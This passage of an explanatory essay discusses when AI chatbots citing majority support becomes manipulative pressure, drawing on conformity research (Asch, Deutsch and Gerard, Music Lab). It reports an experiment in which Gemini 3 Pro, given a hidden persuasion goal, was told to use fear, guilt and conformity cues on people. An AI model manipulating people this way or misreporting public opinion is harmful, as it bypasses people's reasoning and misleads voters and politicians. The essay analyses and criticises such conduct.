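Citing a majority is objectionable when it is used to make disagreement uncomfortable. Like Simon, Akbulut and colleagues separate rational persuasion from manipulation, but they count anything that deliberately bypasses people's capacity to reason as manipulation, not only deception. By that standard, "58% support the tax" can be part of a rational argument, while "almost everyone has accepted this by now, so why haven't you?" is pressure even if the majority is real.

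Pressure may not work very well either. In the policy conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, telling the model to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency, but it did not change significantly more minds or win significantly more petition signatures than giving the model only the hidden goal. The cues included fear and guilt as well as conformity, so this result doesn't show how well majority pressure works on its own. On investment decisions, the instruction did make people somewhat more likely to strengthen a view they already held.

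Another reason for caution is that a popular chatbot can repeat the same error about a policy's popularity to everyone who asks. A person who exaggerates that popularity misleads a few friends, who will hear different exaggerations from other people. For most songs in the Music Lab experiment, false popularity eventually became real. Opinions on policies respond much less to reported support, so falsely reporting that most people support a tax is unlikely to produce a majority for it. The false report could still mislead politicians and campaigners who ask a chatbot what voters want.

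The order of information in an answer could also matter. Deutsch and Gerard's students were much harder to sway when they had written down their own judgement before learning what the group thought. A chatbot could therefore discuss the tax's likely effects first and give the poll figure afterwards, or only on request. It could also report the share of people who disagree, since Asch's subjects found it far easier to disagree with the group when they knew they weren't alone.
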